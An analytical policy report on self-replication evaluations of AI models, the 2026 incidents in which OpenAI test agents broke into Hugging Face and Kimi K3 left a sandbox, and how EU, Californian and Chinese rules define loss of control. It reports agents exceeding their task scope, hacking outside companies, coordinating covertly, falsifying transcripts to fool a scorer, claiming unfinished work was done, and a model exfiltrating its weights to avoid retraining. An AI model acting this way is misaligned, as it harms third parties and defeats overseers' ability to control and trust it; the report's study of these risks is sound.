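In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, the most detailed breakdown of the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI worked backwards from that outcome using a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. It identified four abilities and tests them with 20 groups of tasks.

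| Ability | Sample task | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check with a fabricated document | Models handled cloud websites and cryptocurrency well, but always failed the identity check |
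| Replicating onto computers | Install copies across a network and see whether they can do the same | Models struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Models struggled |

The agents worked in sandboxes with simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers. AISI tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups and on the hardest versions of 9 of them.

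The scores are "pass@10", the probability that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts scores about 52%. It is more appropriate for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed than for one whose first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Models did nothing and claimed to have finished the task, refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. So the scores may understate what the models could have done.

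According to AISI, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, and a developer could use that failure as evidence of safety. Success on every task would not prove that the model could combine them. The inference from failure also depends on whether replication requires every ability on the list. An agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to open an account or pass an identity check, and anyone can already download the weights of an open model. The clearest failure of 2025 therefore offers little reassurance about an open-weight model with good hacking skills.

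### What the rise from 5% to 60% measures

The detailed results confirm the rise that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, but they cover only 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. On those 11, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two unnamed models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

That does not mean that either model had a 60% chance of replicating. If an escape required four independent stages and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four 13% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because an agent may be able to retry, or lower, because the stages are not equally difficult. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also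 have to avoid detection throughout. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not establish whether a model could replicate in those conditions.

The rise is still good evidence of a trend, since it compares older and newer models on the same tasks. But the breakdown by ability dates from the third quarter of 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. Open-weight models have also been catching up with closed models at hacking, a related skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

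### From a break-in to a working copy

In a May 2026 study, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the stages in one continuous run. An agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, transfer a model and its scaffold, and start the copy there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Open-weight models copied themselves, while closed models such as Claude copied one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

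The published success rates leave out runs in which the agent refused the task. The table restores them.

| Model doing the copying | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
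| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The first column of results is the better measure of ability, because users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request, and anyone can train refusals out of an open model. The second column is closer to what happened when the researchers gave the instruction.

Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target machine in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8. It failed mostly at installation, as AISI's results from the same year would suggest. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36 runs, so the stage that had held models back in 2025 had become almost routine, at least on a cooperative machine.

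The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to the smaller Qwen model, running on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, the new copy did the same in Finland, and the next did so in India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it. This is much closer to the 2023 idea of autonomous replication than anything in the Fudan experiments.

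The targets were easy, however. Each had a single simple flaw, no active defences, and a stored password that gave direct access to the rest of the machine. The agents knew where to find the targets, all of which had graphics processors powerful enough to run the model. Few servers on the public internet have such processors, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers that do would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

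### Anthropic's study of October 2026

The need for expensive processors may be a weaker barrier to self-replication than it appears. Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported on 12 October, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

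News coverage tended to run several experiments together. A more detailed Chinese account, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), makes it possible to separate three of them:

- **Running a model on cheap devices.** The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. The researchers did the installation themselves.
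- **Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware.** A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had to get a Llama model with 8 billion running on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight.
- **Spreading through a network.** GLM-5.2 had to distribute the 8-billion-parameter model across eight cloud machines in an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

The first experiment showed that household appliances can run a fairly capable model, though very slowly, and the third showed an agent spreading a model between cloud machines. These findings make it reasonable to forecast that a model could spread by itself through household appliances, but nobody has yet observed this.

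The reports that a Chinese model had replicated itself come from the third experiment, in which GLM-5.2 reached 39 of a possible 40 machines. With only five trials, the true rate of complete success could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. The task was also easier than a real attack. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the testers had removed some security steps.

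More importantly, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model on other machines rather than copying itself, which was a sensible choice for a study of cheap hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), about 93 times as many as the model it installed. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill roughly 1,500 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the smaller model. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes when they combine the steps, so the installed model probably could not have continued replicating reliably by itself.

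Zhou and Freeman report that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" could complete the process, so GLM-5.2 marks the level of ability required, and its Chinese origin is mostly incidental. Its open weights matter more, because its developer can't withdraw them. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a repeat of the test by AISI or a Chinese laboratory would be more convincing than Anthropic's result alone.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. In the Palisade study, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself across four machines in May, but it failed in two-thirds of the standard runs in which it tried, on targets with suitable processors and known addresses. That result therefore doesn't show that a small model has already reached GLM-5.2's level. Both studies are consistent with the view that small models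 can sometimes complete the whole sequence under easy conditions but can't yet do it dependably on unfamiliar equipment.

Another result is relevant to an objection to the Fudan work, that computer viruses also copy themselves but gain no new abilities by spreading. According to 量子位, when agents passed debugging notes to the next generation, the rate of successful installations rose from 45% to as much as 84%. The weights did not change, so the models were no more intelligent. Unlike an ordinary virus, though, later copies benefited from what earlier ones had worked out. This is a modest form of the "adaptation" in METR's original phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation".

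Such a population would also be hard to remove, because there would be no central machine to switch off. Zhou and Freeman expect it to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days, but if it doubled every three days unchecked, one copy would become a million in about two months. In practice, owners would unplug devices, manufacturers would fix flaws and vulnerable targets would run out. The total computing power would also be small. 量子位 reports an estimate that two million infected boxes, the size of a real network of hijacked devices, would together match only about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors.

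Anthropic has not found any fully runaway program of this kind, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026). Still, the study weakens the case for dropping replication thresholds, as Anthropic and its competitors have done, because a developer's internal monitoring would not stop copies of another developer's open-weight model running on a million television boxes.

### How one model can pass one test and fail another

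A hypothetical model with 14 billion parameters is good at installing software but poor at hacking. Given its own files and a password for another machine, it could set up a working copy there, but it would fail without the password. The table compares the results it would get in Fudan's second experiment and Anthropic's network test.

| Step | Fudan requires | Result | Anthropic requires | Result |
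|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach another machine | Log in with a supplied password | Pass | Find and break into machines, with some security steps removed | Fail |
| Transfer a model | Its own weights and scaffold | Pass | A separate, smaller model | Never gets that far |
| Start it | The copy answers a greeting | Pass | The model runs on each machine | Never gets that far |
| **Verdict** | | **Replicated** | | **Did not replicate** |

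Conversely, GLM-5.2's runs in the Anthropic test would fail Fudan's criterion, which requires the new system to have the same functions as the original. A model with 8 billion parameters can't do everything that one with 744 billion can. Fudan's test is therefore stricter about what the agent copies, while Anthropic's is stricter about how it reaches the new machine.

Palisade's runs with open-weight models come closest to meeting both demands, since each model had to break in and then install itself. RepliBench reports a profile of scores with no overall verdict. The hypothetical model would do well on some of its installation tasks and badly on tasks that involve getting past security.

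A rule that mentions "the ability to self-replicate" is therefore incomplete until it specifies what the model must copy, what the testers supply and what defences the model faces. The EU Code leaves these choices to each signatory. One company could use Anthropic's design and accurately report that its model can't replicate, while a competitor using Fudan's design could accurately report that an identical model can.

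### What the tests leave open about propensity

Palisade and Anthropic, like Fudan, told their agents to spread a model, so the scores measure whether agents can do this, not whether they would do it without being told to. AISI's trends report blurs this distinction by defining self-replication as a model copying itself "without being explicitly prompted", even though testers assign the tasks in RepliBench.

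The distinction matters most for the scenario in which a model escapes on its own initiative, and there the evidence is thin.

Refusals are a poor guide to a model's propensity to replicate. In Palisade's experiments, the larger Qwen model refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. A stable aversion to replication would not vary so much. The Qwen models often objected to the break-in as unauthorised access, so the refusals may have had little to do with copying.

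AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests. This is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many opportunities the models had. If a model makes no attempt in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company running a million agent sessions a day would need a far lower rate, and far more runs to establish it. Results from the early models also provide little information, because a model that can't install a copy of itself may give no sign of whether it would replicate if it could.

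Models have attempted to replicate or exfiltrate themselves when researchers set up a conflict or a shortage. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison condition. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* found that more than half of the models it tested attempted replication under operational pressure. These results show that circumstances can greatly affect a model's propensity to make such attempts, but not how common those circumstances are in ordinary work.

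A better test would take an agent known to be capable of self-replication and give it a long, ordinary task thousands of times, with spare machines it could access and no mention of copying. The agent would also have to believe the setting is real, which some models tested in RepliBench already failed to do in 2025.

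## Two incidents of 2026 read against the frameworks

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents long security tasks in an isolated environment, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI thus unintentionally produced some of the evidence about propensity that replication tests lack, though it concerned hacking rather than copying. A few weeks later, an American security firm reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a testing sandbox. Neither incident led to a lasting loss of control, so both are good cases for seeing how the EU Code, SB 53 and version 3.0 of TC260's framework treat partial and temporary loss of control.

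### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR.

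OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that they decided not to stop. On 5 July, the company took a compromised internal software service offline, and it resumed the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to use the rebuilt service to reach the internet and contact one another.

About 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)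 adds that they accessed the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another, unnamed service.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Meanwhile, agents had returned to attacking OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and its security team noticed unusual activity the same day. OpenAI connected its tests to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

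### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

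They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main interest of about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI had never included the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks, so the attack did not improve their scores. Nothing in these findings suggests a plan to escape from people or seize power. But the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A few agents declined to join. The investigators found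 at most six that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

OpenAI later found that a model's rate of compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold. The break-in is therefore strong evidence of what these models did with few safeguards and impossible tasks, but weaker evidence of what they would do for an ordinary customer.

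### Deception without replication

Most of the deception in the break-in was aimed at software. Agents developed ways to make their transcripts show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsified entries, all of them small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, their aim was to fool the scorer. Agents also looked for ways around automated security checks at both companies, and some sent Hugging Face malicious files with innocent-sounding descriptions that could have misled its staff.

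The investigators saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This finding needs some caution because they had too much material to read themselves. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their review also stopped at 13 July, before the agents took over OpenAI's research cluster.

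Neither the investigators' main findings nor OpenAI's summary mentions any agent copying a model's weights. The nearest thing to replication came when the agent that started the message board was running short of its computing budget and sent a file of notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others. OpenAI had launched both agents, so this was not self-replication by Fudan's definition or METR's. But the project outlived the agent that began it, which is one reason people worry about replication. An agent has less need to copy itself when its developer is already running thousands of similar agents.

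### Who tested Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In early August, the American research firm Frontier Security announced that the model had escaped from a sandbox during an evaluation. Accounts differ on the UK AI Security Institute's role. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the tests in the UK. RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) reports more precisely that Frontier Security ran the evaluation and the institute supplied the sandbox software. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* also credits the institute with developing the environment and Frontier Security with the finding.

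The confusion may come from a separate government evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models at hacking.

Kimi K3 got out through a network misconfiguration and reached information outside the test. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models, it did not hack anyone else's website or service. The reason for its behavior is much less clear than it is for OpenAI's agents. The Standard describes the way out as a "shortcut", which suggests that the model was looking for an easier way to complete its task, but this is weak evidence compared with 1,300 transcripts. The flaw in the sandbox probably mattered at least as much as the model's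 skill, since Kimi K3 got out even though other models were better at hacking.

### How the three texts classify each incident

The table applies each text as if it covered the company concerned. In practice, Chinese guidance does not cover OpenAI's tests in America or Frontier Security's, and Moonshot has not signed the EU Code.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | TC260 version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face break-in** | | | |
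| Loss of control? | Yes, on a broad reading | Not a reportable one, because nobody was injured | Yes, as agents behaving outside human control |
| Deception? | Yes, a source of risk to assess | Arguable | Arguable |
| Replication? | None known | Not a category | Not on its list of behaviours |
| Report due? | Probably, to the AI Office within 5 days | No, in California's view; otherwise to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | No duty |
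| Possible sanction | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation if a report was due | None under the framework |
| **Kimi K3 escape** | | | |
| Loss of control? | Doubtful; closer to a near miss | No | A partial match |
| Deception? | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Replication? | None reported | Not a category | Not on its list of behaviours |
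| Report due? | Probably not | No | No duty |
| Possible sanction | None under the Code; the AI Act might still apply | None | None under the framework |

### Whether OpenAI lost control

From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents pursued a project that nobody had given them, and the people responsible did not know its extent. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and it began stopping the runs once it understood what was happening. The EU Code defines loss of control as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The break-in meets this definition if losing any one of these abilities is enough, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, but not if people must lose all three.

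European officials use the broader reading. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", after it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German website in the spring. OpenAI more cautiously calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are now possible, and reserves "real loss of control" for something more capable models might cause.

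The break-in falls well short of the stricter definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, and it was neither. On Apollo Research's scale the break-in would be a deviation, since people contained it and no reported damage comes near $1.4 billion. That label seems too mild for an attack by 700 agents on another company's servers. The scale measures harm that has already happened, but the break-in was alarming mostly because of how far the agents got before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

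Even the broad reading fits the Kimi K3 incident poorly. The testers failed to contain the model, but no account suggests that they could not direct it or turn it off, so the incident is better described as a security problem than as a loss of control. The OECD entry is consistent with this assessment, as it records no direct harm but a plausible route to future harm.

### Whether a report was due in Europe

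OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its models were probably responsible for the break-in. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, the first report was due by 25 July. Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. Herbosch considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

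The main difficulty is that Article 55 may not cover the research model chiefly responsible, because OpenAI never released it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and OpenAI says that agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The AI Office could therefore treat the break-in as an incident involving a released model, even though Sol accounted for only about one agent in twenty. OpenAI could answer that it was testing Sol without the safeguards its customers get, but the reporting duty would mean little if switching off safeguards exempted a model.

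It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the term "serious incident" for high-risk AI systems but expressly leaves aside the separate duty on general-purpose models. OpenAI's conduct doesn't settle the matter. It filed a report about the German website, where its agents had written about 18,000 posts without causing measurable harm, but according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report another security incident, known as RubyGems.

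The Commission may not need to prove that a report was late. In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's model had also gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Any fine for conduct in July would face a further objection, because the Commission's power to impose fines began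 on 2 August.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

California decided that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt and no reported damage came near $1 billion, so only the law's deception clause could have applied. The number of agents, the length of the attack and the number of servers made no difference.

The exclusion in the California law's deception clause covers only tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

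Two other conditions are harder to satisfy. First, the deception must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it is doubtful that fooling an automated scorer does that. Faking the automated health checks on OpenAI's infrastructure, which the investigators also describe, is a better example. Second, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the break-in as a warning to the world would support that claim, but the small tests of falsified records would be weak evidence on their own. California's conclusion is probably right on the letter of the law, but it depends more on these two conditions than on the exclusion for evaluations.

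In November, California instead sued under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which uses SB 53's definitions. The state is asking for an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to remove a nuisance). OpenAI says that before the break-in it monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It adds that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This account may help the state, because a court could read it as evidence that OpenAI neglected an available precaution, though it could also be read as candour about a lesson learned.

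Other states have also acted without relying on an AI-specific law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August over its "complete lack of oversight".

SB 53 covers even less of the Kimi K3 case. Moonshot counts as a frontier developer only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Even if it did, the deception clause requires a report only when a model deceives its own developer, and independent evaluators ran this test.

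### Version 3.0 and the benefit of hindsight

TC260's latest framework describes the break-in most closely. Its list of behaviours includes taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation and bypassing protections, and OpenAI's agents did both. The agents also fit a separate item on agents that form their own intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. Whether they fit the item on deception is doubtful, because the Chinese text refers to deceiving 评测人员, the people who carry out an evaluation, and the agents mostly tried to deceive a program. A sensible regulator would probably ignore the difference, because people rely on the program's results.

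The relevant example in the framework's box describes models that escape isolation and then break into real external systems. Kimi K3 matches only half of this example. It also matches one of the listed behaviours, "bypassing safety protections", if that includes going through a gap that someone left by mistake.

TC260 published version 3.0 in September, after both incidents had become public, so its close fit with them is not evidence of foresight. In July the current version was 2.0, and its main scenario was quite different. The EU Code, however, was a year old when the agents attacked, and it already set a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches and told companies to treat a model as a possible insider threat.

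Among the texts that create duties, the EU Code therefore fits a temporary loss of control best, although it is seriously weak on unreleased models. Version 3.0 describes such a loss of control better, but a Chinese company whose agents did the same thing would not have to report it under that text. SB 53's reporting rules apply once a loss of control has injured someone or become a catastrophe. Before that, they apply only if a model deceives its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way, though SB 53's planning duties start sooner.

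### How each side described the other's incident

American state officials have treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a company's failure. In a 4 August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that its agent had escaped and spent several days hacking another firm. A statement from the Iowa Attorney General accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls. Chinese officials have focused more on the technology than on OpenAI. TC260 names no company in its box, and the CAC official who spoke of "extreme loss-of-control risks" in September was describing escapes from test environments in general.

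Western reports on Kimi K3 usually identified it as Chinese in the headline, but several also pointed out that American models had done worse. Insurance Journal (2026) compared the incident with the earlier American cases, in which models had hacked outside institutions, and noted that anyone can download and alter Kimi K3. Most headlines used "escapes" or "breaks out", the same words reporters had used for OpenAI's agents. Someone who read only the headlines could easily think the two incidents were alike, although Kimi K3 went through a misconfigured network and OpenAI's agents spent days inside another company's servers.

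The two cases also became public in different ways. Kimi K3 was publicly available, so Frontier Security could test it and publish the result without Moonshot's permission. Outsiders could not test OpenAI's research model, and the first public sign of what it had done came from the company it attacked.

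## Whether the shared wording reflects a shared threat model

By September 2026, official texts from the EU, California and China all described AI systems that get out of people's control. It is harder to tell whether their drafters feared the same events, partly because the usual Chinese term is broader than the English one.

### What the Chinese term covers

The Chinese for "loss of control" is 失控 (shikong), an everyday word that combines the characters for "lose" and "control" and that people also use for a skidding car. In December 2025, CISS, Tsinghua University's research centre on international security, published a glossary entry on what the word means for AI. The author, the military-law scholar Li Qiang, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Writers generally treat shikong as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how much control they expected to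 have.

Li describes two dimensions of loss of control. A machine may stop working according to its rules or its users' wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. Under Li's proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if either it does not run as people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

Shikong covers a warehouse robot that hits a shelf because of a faulty sensor, even if a worker can switch it off at once. It also covers a robot whose off switch fails, or whose software blocks the switch to meet a delivery quota. At the extreme, it covers version 2.0's scenario of an AI that competes with humanity for control, which Li quotes in full. The EU Code is almost certainly not meant to cover the faulty sensor.

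Li also suggests adapting two tests from international law on armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered it. By analogy, OpenAI had something like overall control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since it launched them and set their tasks, but it did not have effective control of the attack, because nobody had ordered it. The analogy is limited because lawyers use these tests to decide who is responsible, while an engineer needs to know who can stop the system.

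In version 3.0, TC260 uses 失控 in several of these senses. A passage on robots that work in groups lists 单体失控, a single machine out of control, among the faults that could set off a chain of accidents in a warehouse or on a production line. The principle on preventing loss of control uses the same word for the behaviour of agents. For the catastrophic case, the committee uses a different phrase, 脱离人类控制, "escape from human control". Chinese news coverage uses other terms too. The headline of a September report carried by the broadcaster 青州广电 described the Hugging Face break-in as 越界, "crossing a boundary".

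Translating every shikong as "loss of control" makes Chinese texts look more concerned with runaway AI than they are. English usage is also unsettled. Apollo Research looked for a common definition in the AI literature, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and ended up proposing its own three degrees of loss of control.

### The four texts compared

The table compares four texts on the six elements of a threat model. The TC260 column covers version 3.0's item on model behaviour and its principle on preventing loss of control.

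| Element | EU Code | SB 53 | TC260 version 3.0 | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What acts | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | A frontier model | Current models and agents | A model that tends to undermine control |
| Trigger | Left to each company's scenarios | None | An assigned goal that the rules obstruct | Environment, tendency and ability present together |
| Steps | Eight sources in no order, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking | Evades control; deceives its developer | Takes permissions and resources, bypasses protections, deceives evaluators | Deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication |
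| Harm | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Safety limits fail and people cannot intervene | Control is lost with no clear path to regaining it |
| Warning sign | Tiers that the company writes | Thresholds that the company writes | Behaviour already seen in tests, without numbers | Yellow lines, some with numbers |
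| Response | Reduce the risk or stop; report serious incidents | Follow the company's own framework; report mainly after injury | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red, all voluntary |

The four texts agree most about the source of the threat and how it behaves. Each describes a model that evades control by the people in charge of it, with deception as one of its methods. All except SB 53 also include resource acquisition, self-replication or both.

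The frameworks differ most in how they treat harm, with Chinese and Western frameworks on both sides. Suppose an agent escapes from a test for one afternoon and injures nobody. TC260's description covers this case, and so does the EU Code's if read broadly. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it. The Shanghai definition also excludes it, because the developer regained control by evening.

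Only TC260 names a trigger, an obstructed goal, and it is the one that best fits what OpenAI's agents did. On this element, the non-binding Chinese text has a more specific threat model than either Western text.

### Evidence that the threat model is shared

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese, European and American rules are converging. The team, which includes researchers at Tsinghua, Fudan and Oxford, describes a loss-of-control event as one in which an AI evades its creators, then acquires resources to replicate and gain power. They find this threat model in TC260's framework and write that the dangers named in SB 53 "directly parallel" those TC260 identifies.

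They also expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a scale they consider consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This is good evidence that Chinese officials take AI emergencies seriously, but weaker evidence about what they expect to cause one, since "AI security" could also mean a cyberattack or a poisoned dataset.

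Chinese and Western scientists have jointly made more specific statements. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Their co-authors included Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all prominent in Chinese AI research and policy.

The same three sit on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Five of the committee's 14 members work at Chinese organisations: these three, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to produce the document after a meeting in May 2026. They include Pan Xudong, from the Fudan experiments, four more people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two from CAICT, and staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei.

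The contributors define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", the same phrase the Shanghai framework uses. In their section on assessing the risk, they cite Fudan's experiments beside the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench. They add that such tests show what happens under particular conditions of "model, scaffold, environment, task, and budget", the same five things Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab wants evaluators to report. Chinese and Western researchers now describe the evidence in the same terms, whichever text came first.

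The three joint statements show that a group of senior scientists has held this view steadily for two years, but they are weaker evidence of how widely others share it. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus speak for themselves, not their employers, and call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Its list of contributors names an official from the EU's AI Office but nobody from the CAC or TC260, although Zhou chairs a standards group that appears to belong to TC260. The statements are also not independent of one another, because Yao and Bengio signed the 2024 IDAIS red lines, co-wrote the May 2024 *Science* article and helped to steer the Consensus.

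Similar experiments, like similar wording, are limited evidence of a shared threat model, because later teams took their research question from earlier ones, as scientists normally do. Still, researchers in Shanghai have spent money and computing time on the question, which suggests that they see the shared wording as more than a formality.

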